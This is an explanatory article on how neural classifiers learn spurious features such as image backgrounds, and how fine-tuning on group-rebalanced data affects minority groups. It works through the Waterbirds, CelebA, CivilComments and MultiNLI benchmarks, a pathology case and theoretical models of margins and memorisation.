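# Fine-tuning a classifier on rebalanced data: what happens to minority groups and spurious correlations

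## Groups, spurious features and the two training stages

Fine-tuning on rebalanced data is a way to repair a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. If most of the waterbirds in its training photographs float on water, the program can score well by recognising water, but it will then misclassify a mallard in a forest. Fine-tuning trains the same program further on a second dataset, in which mallards in forests are no longer rare. Accuracy on such pictures often rises, but it is harder to establish what has changed inside the classifier. It may no longer detect water, or it may detect water as well as before and give it no weight. It may also misclassify some pictures that it used to get right.

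### Loss, representation and last layer

The classifiers in question are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers known as weights. For each input the network computes a score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. A loss function measures how bad the scores are on one example whose correct class, the label, is known. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

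L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss on that example. Each example counts equally, so a kind of picture that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight in the average. Networks also tend to rely on whichever cue is easier to learn.

It helps to cut the network in two. Every layer but the final one serves to turn the input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the representation. (In ResNet-50, a common image network, the list has 2,048 entries.) The last layer is a weighted sum. With two classes it computes a single score,

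s(x) = w · φ(x) + b,

and the answer is "waterbird" if s(x) is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. The margin of an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, and a negative margin is an error. A property of the picture can be plainly readable in φ(x) and still have no influence on s(x), if the weights in w cancel it out.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore keep two sets of data out of training. They use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set for the final measurement.

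### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a set of composite images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

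The kind of bird is the core feature, a property that determines the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Within each class, the largest group is the majority group and any other is a minority group.

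A rule could classify each image by its background alone, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label is called the majority share, λ, and a balanced dataset has λ = 0.5. The rule would be wrong on all the other 240 images, so it would score 0% on both minority groups. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups, is used to detect this kind of failure.

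Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because a test set as skewed as the training set would contain too few birds from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them reliably. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. The background rule would classify exactly half of the test images correctly. Published average accuracies do not reflect this drop because, by convention, they weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data, which brings the rule's average back to 95%.

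Trained networks fall between this rule and a true bird recogniser. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM until it fitted every training image, including those from minority groups. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so the network was using the bird to some extent.

Waterbirds has known defects. Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and background photographs that already contained birds. After they corrected both problems, an ERM network reached 80.8% on the worst group, which they compared with the 60% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. But the two figures come from different training runs, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for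 Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 73.8% from an ERM network on data built with the original procedure, so details of training may account for much of the gap. Most researchers still use the uncorrected version. The pasted pictures also look unnatural, and *SpurLens* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, notes that such models may make errors for that reason alone. Even so, all the models in that study showed significant performance gaps linked to the background, without any training on Waterbirds.

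### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this research. The table gives the number of training examples in each group, as LaBonte and colleagues count them.

| Benchmark | Label | Training examples, by value of the spurious feature | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | woman: 71,629 | man: 66,874 |
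| | blond | woman: 22,880 | man: 1,387 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity term: 148,186 | identity term: 90,337 |
| | toxic | no identity term: 12,731 | identity term: 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation is lopsided because 98% of the men are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for never answering "blond". Classifiers usually fail on blond men, a narrower failure than on Waterbirds.

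The hair labels are also unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled 1,000 of the images and disagreed about blond hair on 101. CelebA's own blond-hair labels differ within 112 of 5,068 pairs of images that show the same face, compared with 12 for the gender labels. Errors at this rate matter little in a group of 70,000 but could matter a great deal in a group of 1,387. If 1% of the dark-haired men were mislabeled as blond, they would make up nearly half of the men labeled blond. The true figure is unknown because Wu and colleagues did not break the errors down by gender. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a single image changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

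The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is any mention of an identity from a list that covers gender, LGBT people, race and religion. The link is mild, since 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. LaBonte and colleagues point out that two versions of the dataset are in use. One merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no feature, as in the table, and the other keeps them separate. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

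In MultiNLI each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a clue to the label. Of the pairs with one of these words in the second sentence, 76% are contradictions. The rarest group is entailment with a negation. The spurious feature is usually misleading in a minority group, but contradictions with a negation are also a minority group by size, and there the clue gives the right answer. The same is true of men who are not blond in CelebA.

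Results on one of these datasets may not carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how benchmarks ranked 22 training methods, and the method that came first on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image dataset. They reasoned that two benchmarks should rank methods similarly if the spurious correlation makes both tasks harder to a similar degree. Waterbirds, CelebA and, somewhat less clearly, CivilComments fit this expectation. MultiNLI did not, so results on it are weak evidence about spurious correlations in general, even though ERM does fail on some of its groups.

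### A case from pathology

In medical data, the correlations already exist among the patients. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examines networks that predict a tumour's molecular markers from microscope images of tissue, which could be a cheap substitute for laboratory tests. In colorectal cancer, one such marker, a mutation in the gene BRAF, often occurs with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, and the networks used this association to predict BRAF status.

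The team tested the networks on more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Overall accuracy was often high, but it fell substantially within subgroups such as tumours that all had microsatellite instability, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. For certain tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gave around 75%. In The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, the researchers warn that confusing the two markers "would misguide treatment selection".

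Microsatellite instability corresponds to the background in Waterbirds, and patients with only one of the two markers form the minority groups. The core feature in Waterbirds is the bird, which is visible and so can be learned. A tissue slide, however, may show little trace of the BRAF mutation, and if so, no amount of rebalancing the patients will enable a network to detect it.

### The two-stage experiment

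The first stage trains a network by ERM on a dataset D₁ with a majority share well above 0.5, which yields weights θ₁. The second stage continues training from θ₁ on a dataset D₂ whose groups are closer to equal in size, which yields θ₂. The experimenter then compares the two networks on the original examples in D₁, a test set divided by group, and, for some questions, altered copies of the test images.

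The first stage usually starts from a network already trained on a large general collection, such as the ImageNet photographs, rather than from random weights. Many papers therefore call the first stage itself "fine-tuning", which can be confusing. Both stages of the experiment come after the general training.

Experiments differ in which weights they update in the second stage. Last-layer retraining freezes the representation φ and fits only a new w and b, which takes little compute. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Experiments also differ in whether D₂ is drawn from D₁ or consists of new examples. This matters because a network that has memorised D₁ already has almost no loss on examples drawn from it, which leaves little for the second stage to correct.

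A change between θ₁ and θ₂ may not come from the better balance. Longer training, a different learning rate or a much smaller dataset can also change a network. Comparing θ₂ with the result of a second stage that has the same length, learning rate and dataset size, but uses data that is still imbalanced, isolates the effect of rebalancing.

### Three ways to rebalance

An experimenter can reduce the imbalance between groups by removing examples from the larger groups, repeating examples from the smaller ones, or reweighting, which leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on the rarer examples. LaBonte and colleagues call these methods subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. Some papers use "reweighting" to mean upsampling.

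Removal equalises the four Waterbirds groups by keeping 56 images from each and discarding the other 4,571. Repetition equalises them without discarding any images, but each image of a waterbird on land then appears in training about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land (3,498 / 56 ≈ 62). Reweighting instead gives each waterbird-on-land image about 62 times the weight of a landbird-on-land image in the loss. Repetition and reweighting have the same effect on the loss when averaged over the random draws. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a related method, shifts the weights during training towards the group with the highest current loss.

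Each technique can equalise the classes or the groups, and equalising the classes can leave the groups very unequal. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If one removes landbirds at random until 1,113 are left, about 1,057 of those will be on land and 56 on water. The classes are now equal, but the background still agrees with the label in 95% of the images, so the background rule is as accurate as before. LaBonte and colleagues found that this form of class balancing lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because it discards most of the landbirds on water. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the larger class is "not blond", so balancing keeps all 1,387 blond men and increases their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In MultiNLI, the classes are already equal but the groups are very unequal.

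Class balancing is attractive because it needs only the class labels. Group balancing also requires knowing what the spurious feature is and recording its value for every example.

### Four meanings of "forgotten"

Suppose the second stage improves a network's results on waterbirds in forests. Whether the network has "forgotten" what it learned in the first stage depends on what "forgotten" means, since people use the word for at least four different events.

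The second stage can make the network misclassify a training image that it classified correctly after the first. For example, it might correctly label a small, blurred sparrow in a bamboo forest after the first stage but label it "waterbird" after the second. The network had relied mostly on the forest, and once the background has less influence, the bird's outline is not enough to classify the image correctly. Running both networks on D₁ and comparing their predictions image by image reveals such errors.

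A group's test accuracy can change. For instance, accuracy on the 642 test waterbirds on land might rise from 60% to 85%. Test accuracy is measured on pictures the network has never trained on, so it can't be inferred from how the network classifies individual training images. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly but still got 40% of its worst test group wrong. A group's accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change, as when 30 pictures go from wrong to right and 30 others go from right to wrong.

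A feature can disappear from the representation. One can test whether the background has disappeared by training a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict it from φ(x). If the probe does no better than chance on a test set with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, φ(x) no longer contains background information that a last layer could use.

Finally, a feature can remain in the representation even though the output no longer depends on it. The probe still separates forest from lake easily, but the score s(x) barely changes when the background behind the same gull changes from lake to forest. Detecting this requires changing the image and measuring the effect on the output, because neither a probe alone nor group accuracy can show it.

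There is good evidence that a network can contain a feature and make poor use of it, though the clearest case concerns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ERM network that scored 73.8% on its worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Another network, trained without minority examples, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds outweighed the bird features in their predictions. Blanking out part of a picture is an imperfect test, as they note, because the network still processes the blank area as input. In pictures that pair a spurious handwritten digit with a second object, for example, a network may treat a blanked-out digit as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. They therefore also trained probes on the representation, which they call decoding.

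Which of the four events can occur depends on which weights are trained. Last-layer retraining leaves φ unchanged, so it can lose examples, change group accuracies and stop the output from depending on the background, but it cannot remove the background from the representation, as full fine-tuning can. This matters in practice because, while the background can still be read from φ(x), later training on imbalanced data can restore the old dependence just by adjusting w.

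## Why the spurious feature is learned first and stays in the network

On Waterbirds, ERM often produces networks that rely more on the background than on the bird, even though the bird predicts the label more reliably. Gradient descent learns easy features faster than hard ones, and once a network has learned an easy feature, the gradient for learning the hard one is weaker. This is difficult to study in photographs because researchers cannot measure exactly how much harder a mallard is to recognise than a lake. Much of the evidence therefore comes from artificial data, in which researchers set the difficulty of each feature.

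### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions of the input over complex ones. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR. Every image in one class showed a 0 and a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change them. Larger networks and combinations of several networks behaved the same way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this experiment, but its later spectral analysis found that networks trained on this task do pick up the vehicle.

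"Simple" has several meanings in this research. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that networks first learn how the class averages differ, then how inputs vary together, and only later more complex statistics. It also raises the rival explanation that networks may merely favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that the common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple.

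*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, where a description consists of a rule plus the information needed to correct its errors. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background is short but leaves 5% of the examples to correct. The corrections get longer as the dataset grows, while the description of a bird detector does not. The theory therefore predicts that a learner will move from the shortcut to the complex feature once it has enough data. It also predicts that in other cases more data will do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor.

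Simplicity bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, on recognising digits in images with one added spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient on small random batches of examples, while Muon learns different features at more equal rates. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright.

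### Features made of bits

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses strings of bits, each +1 or −1, instead of images. Each string contains core, spurious and irrelevant bits. A function f_c of the core bits gives the label, and a function f_s of the spurious bits gives a second value, also +1 or −1. To generate an example, the experimenter picks a string at random, with probability λ from those on which f_c and f_s agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. As in Waterbirds, the core feature always matches the label, and the spurious feature matches it in a fraction λ of the data.

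Qiu and colleagues used two families of functions, parities and staircases, to control how hard the features are to learn. A parity is the product of its bits, so the parity of (+1, −1, +1, +1) is −1. Changing any bit flips the result, so knowing all the bits but one reveals nothing about it. The time gradient descent needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits. A staircase is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Networks learn it one step at a time, as they seem to learn many real tasks, and the time grows only polynomially. The main experiments paired a 4-bit spurious parity with a 10-bit core parity, and a 7-bit spurious staircase with a 14-bit core staircase, both at λ = 0.9. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained with SGD on fresh examples throughout, so memorisation played no part.

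To measure what the output depends on, they averaged f_c(x) · sign(h(x)) over all strings with equal weight, where h(x) is the network's score. This average, the core correlation, is 1 if the network is always right, 0 if it does no better than chance, and 0.95 if its accuracy is 97.5%. The spurious correlation is the same average with f_s in place of f_c. The two correlations add up to at most 1, because f_c and f_s disagree on half of all strings and the output can match only one of them there. A high core correlation therefore forces the spurious correlation to be low, regardless of which features the network still contains.

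Qiu and colleagues trained a probe on balanced data to decode each feature from the network. The decoded correlation is the correlation between the probe's output and the feature on further examples. Both decoded correlations can be close to 1 in the same network, unlike the plain correlations.

### How the easy feature delays the hard one

Qiu and colleagues counted how many epochs the core correlation took to reach 0.95. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The majority share λ made little difference up to about 0.8, after which training time rose steeply. With unlimited fresh examples, the network still fitted the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99. With a fixed dataset, the delay could become permanent. Many runs on 20,000 parity examples ended with a low core correlation.

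The spurious feature gains its lead in the first steps of training. In the parity task, the initial gradient on the spurious bits is 2λ − 1 times what it would be if f_s were the label, while the gradient on the core bits does not depend on λ. The gradient for a parity shrinks by a factor of about √n with each additional bit, where n is the length of the string. The initial gradient for a 4-bit spurious parity is therefore larger than that for a 10-bit core parity by a factor of order n³, and multiplying by 2λ − 1 = 0.8 reduces this only slightly.

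The same factor appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which analyses a different model with the simplifying assumption that the weights move very little. In that model, the spurious feature grows faster than the core feature at first if its strength times 2λ − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. This means it must be more than about 11% stronger than the core feature at λ = 0.95, and more than five times as strong at λ = 0.6.

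Suppose the network has now learned the spurious feature and nothing else. To minimise the cross-entropy loss, it should give the label that f_s indicates a probability of exactly λ, since that is how often f_s is right. The score and the probability are related by the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the best score is

h(x) = ln(λ/(1−λ)) · f_s(x).

The quantity ln(λ/(1−λ)) is the log-odds. It is 2.94 at λ = 0.95 and 0 at λ = 0.5.

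An example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Majority examples make up a share λ of the data and each pulls with strength 1 − λ. Minority examples make up a share 1 − λ and each pulls with strength λ. Each side contributes λ(1−λ), so the total pull towards the core feature is 2λ(1−λ). Without a spurious correlation, p would be 0.5 for every example at this point and the total would be 0.5. The core feature's gradient has therefore shrunk by the factor

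2λ(1−λ) / 0.5 = 4λ(1−λ).

The remaining pull is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. It changes slowly near 0.5 and falls steeply near 1, which fits the threshold that Qiu and colleagues observed. Minority examples supply half of the remaining pull at every λ, even when they are only 1% of the data.

A network does not always learn the two features one after the other. In the staircase task it learned both at once, which is a problem for methods that find minority examples by looking for early mistakes. Pretraining also matters. Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet kept a low spurious correlation throughout, whereas networks that started from random weights never learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. A pretrained network already has features that help to identify birds, so the order of learning matters less than how much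 weight the network ends up giving each feature.

### A proof for a two-layer network

The 4λ(1−λ) calculation starts from a network that has already learned the spurious feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove how training reaches that state and what follows, for one simple task. They use λ for the minority share, but λ is the majority share above, so μ denotes the minority share here.

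Each input has d bits. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither bit alone helps predict the label. The third bit is the spurious feature and agrees with the label with probability 1 − μ. The remaining bits are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. SGD trains both layers together on fresh batches, with a learning rate (step size) η.

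Training passes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short, about √(log d / d)/η steps. In every neuron, the sign of the incoming weight on the third bit comes to match the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight, so the neuron pushes the output towards the value of that bit.
- **Phase Ib** takes about log(log d)/η steps. The weights on the third bit grow geometrically. The XOR weights also grow geometrically, but the additional push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind. By the end, the network predicts from the third bit alone on nearly all inputs.
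- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The margin is now close to some value γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples. The spurious weights grow more slowly but keep growing, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ), up to lower-order terms.

The theorem describes the network at the end of Phase II. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), where C is a large constant, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. Reaching this point takes on the order of log(d)/η steps or slightly fewer, depending on the size of the initial weights. Margalit Glasgow had earlier shown that a similar amount of training is enough to learn XOR without a spurious feature.

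The proof requires a small learning rate, small initial weights, more than about log⁵ d neurons and batches much larger than d. The most restrictive assumption is that μ is far below 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink to zero as the number of bits grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this an "extreme" correlation. They need this assumption only for Phase II, but the theorem still doesn't cover a minority share fixed at 5%, as in Waterbirds. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later.

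Their analysis indicates that if μ is constant instead, the suppression of XOR should eventually stop getting stronger. In Phase II, each step changes a spurious weight in proportion to 1 − μ − σ(γ). This quantity reaches zero, and the spurious weights stop growing, when γ = ln((1−μ)/μ), the same log-odds at which the spurious-only network of Qiu and colleagues settles.

For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, from simulations with 100 bits and 10 neurons. When μ was large enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature. In a calculation for one idealised neuron, XOR also overtakes the spurious feature, and the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2μ(1−μ) · ln((1−μ)/μ). The rate is 0.28 at a minority share of 5% and 0.09 at 1%, so XOR takes considerably longer to overtake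 the spurious feature when the minority is smaller. There is still no full proof for constant μ, and the analysis has not been extended to deeper networks, reused training data or several competing spurious features.

### Separate subnetworks

The neurons in these simulations split between the spurious and core features, as Qiu and colleagues had found in their Boolean networks. There, some neurons acquired large weights on the spurious bits early and kept them. The neurons that later learned the core feature had not learned the spurious bits at the start. A four-layer network showed the same split, and core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer before.

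Part of their theory explains why spurious neurons do not become core neurons. If a neuron's weight on each spurious bit is larger than the sum of its weights on the core bits, the average gradient on its core weights is exactly zero once the network responds uniformly to both features. These neurons use up capacity, so a small network may have too few others to learn the core feature.

The evidence from images is weaker, because no single input weight corresponds to "water" or "beak". Qiu and colleagues trained one probe for the bird and another for the background, and counted the neurons with sizeable weights in each. On Waterbirds they found 135 core neurons and 72 spurious neurons, with 6 in both sets. But two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the representation's 2,048 neurons, would share about five. The small overlap is what we would expect if the two features used neurons independently,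 so it does not show that training keeps them apart.

Earlier experiments on Colored MNIST, in which each digit usually appears in one colour, support this. According to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used balanced data to find a subset of a colour-reliant network's weights that predicts only the digit, with high accuracy and without extensive retraining. The network already contained most of what it needed to read the digits, even though its predictions relied mainly on colour.

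### Why the feature stays

A network can keep the spurious feature after it learns the core one. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high at large λ long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was near 0.6, the correlation declined as the network learned the core feature.

They explain this with a model that reduces the network to two numbers. Let the score be γc · f_c(x) + γs · f_s(x), where γc is the core margin and γs the spurious margin. The features agree on majority examples, whose total margin is γc + γs, and disagree on minority examples, whose total margin is γc − γs. The average loss is

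L = −λ ln σ(γc + γs) − (1−λ) ln σ(γc − γs).

Now hold γc fixed and look for the γs that minimises the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to γs to zero gives

λ / (1 + e^(γc+γs)) = (1−λ) / (1 + e^(γc−γs)).

The left side is the pull of the majority examples, which favours a larger γs, and the right side is the opposing pull of the minority. Writing u for e^γs and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation,

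(1−λ) e^γc · u² − (2λ−1) · u − λ e^γc = 0,

whose positive root is

u = [(2λ−1) + √((2λ−1)² + 4λ(1−λ) e^(2γc))] / [2(1−λ) e^γc].

The best spurious margin is γs = ln u. The table gives its value for several majority shares.

| Majority share λ | γc = 0 | γc = 2 | γc = 4 | Limit as γc grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
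| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

At γc = 0 the network has not learned the core feature, and the best γs is the log-odds given earlier. As γc grows, the middle term of the quadratic becomes negligible and u² approaches λ/(1−λ). The best γs therefore approaches half the log-odds, which is 1.47 at λ = 0.95.

This contradicts a statement in *Complexity Matters* that γs tends to 0 as γc tends to infinity. The statement holds only at λ = 0.5. The loss and the ratio γs/γc do tend to zero, so the spurious feature accounts for an ever smaller part of the score. The error does not undermine the paper's conclusion. Qiu and colleagues say the feature persists because real training stops at a finite γc, but on imbalanced data the best γs stays above zero however well the network learns the core feature.

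In this noise-free model, a network can also classify every example correctly while still using the spurious feature. If γs takes its best value for each γc at λ = 0.95, minority examples have a negative margin until γc reaches about 1.81. Beyond that point, the network classifies them correctly but less confidently than majority examples. At γc = 4, the margin is 2.49 for minority examples and 5.51 for majority examples.

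The benefit of keeping the feature depends heavily on λ. When γc is large, the best γs cuts the remaining loss to 2√(λ(1−λ)) times what it would be with γs = 0, a reduction of 56% at λ = 0.95 but only 2% at λ = 0.6. This small benefit may help explain why the feature fades near λ = 0.6, although the model does not predict that it will vanish from the representation.

An earlier result on linear classifiers supports the corrected limit. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) considered data in which the most robust classifier would ignore the spurious feature. They proved that the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Their upper bound on the ratio is proportional to ln(λ/(1−λ))/ln t, as one would expect if γs settled near half the log-odds while γc kept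 growing like ln t. The bound is zero at λ = 0.5.

They also tested the effect of frequency alone. They made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it mismatched, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature. Frequency therefore matters even when the features stay the same, as the rival explanation in *Position* would suggest.

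The two-number model leaves out noise, and noise can make the problem worse. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each. One value predicted the label perfectly, another was a spurious feature ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier fitted all the training data, but its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority and 30% on the minority. It had used the spurious feature to classify the majority and the noise to memorise the minority training examples.

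### The optimiser and the learning rate

How much of the spurious feature remains depends on the training procedure as well as on λ. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They used the staircase data with a 1-bit spurious feature, an 8-bit core feature and λ = 0.9. At comparable training loss, the decoded spurious correlation was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam, and the decoded core correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. Qiu and colleagues used SGD, so their results may overstate how much of the spurious feature a network trained with Adam retains.

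A larger learning rate can have a similar effect. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) start with the phase when a network gets majority examples right and minority examples wrong. Large steps make the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its mistakes. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the few minority examples come to dominate the gradient, as if their weight had been increased. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates repeatedly reset the spurious subnetwork, whereas small learning rates let it survive while the network memorises the minority examples.

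If they are right, the two-number model is wrong to assume that γs settles at its best value. Their evidence for the mechanism is mainly correlational. Balanced test accuracy was higher in training runs where minority examples had at some point accounted for a larger share of the loss. In runs on Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10, an early focus on spurious features faded at a learning rate of 0.1 but not at 0.001.

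### What balanced data changes

At λ = 0.5 the quadratic reduces to u² = 1, so the best spurious margin is zero whatever the value of γc. The table's entry for λ = 0.95 and γc = 4 illustrates how a second stage would move the margin toward zero. At γs = 1.51, the probability of the correct label falls short of 1 by 0.077 on minority examples and by 0.004 on majority examples, so the gradient with respect to γs is 19 times as large for each minority example. In the first stage, majority examples outnumber minority examples 19 to 1, so the two groups' opposing gradients cancel and γs stays at 1.51. Once the groups are equal in size, the minority's total gradient is larger and γs falls.

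γs can fall without the feature disappearing from the representation. The spurious margin is the product of how strongly the spurious neurons respond to the input and the size of their outgoing weights. The loss depends only on this product, so a network that detects the background but gives it no weight has the same loss as one that cannot detect it. The gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so as the outgoing weight approaches zero, the gradient that could remove the detector does too.

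Balanced data thus removes the benefit of using the spurious feature but does not erase the feature from the network. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a parity network on balanced data, the mean outgoing weight of the spurious neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01, but the neurons did not change. If every weight can change, unused neurons might still decay, for instance under weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The fading near λ = 0.6 shows that a spurious feature can become harder to decode when it is not very useful. But this occurred in networks that were learning the core feature from scratch, whereas a second stage of training starts from a network that may already have learned both features.

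## Memorised minority examples and the limits of reweighting

In the two-number model, balancing the groups shrinks the spurious margin because minority examples have a higher loss than majority ones. A large network can also remove that loss by memorising the minority examples. It can recognise each training image of a waterbird on land by details that no other picture shares, such as a tangle of bamboo, and still classify everything else by the background. Such a network classifies every minority training example correctly but still gets many new ones wrong. Because its training loss is already low, a second stage of training has little to correct.

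### How memorisation replaces the core feature

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested what memorisation adds to a spurious correlation by training a classifier on two versions of an artificial task. Both versions had a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples and was scaled so that the classifier learned it faster. One version also gave every example its own random noise values. Without the noise, the classifier used the spurious feature first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and did well on new minority examples. With the noise, it used the noise values to memorise the minority examples, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues had done, and never shifted to the core feature.

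Once the noise values have brought the loss on a minority example close to zero, its gradient is also close to zero, so the example no longer moves the classifier towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise values and a strong spurious feature. In this setting, as the dataset grows, training accuracy approaches 100%, but the prediction on a new input almost always follows the spurious feature.

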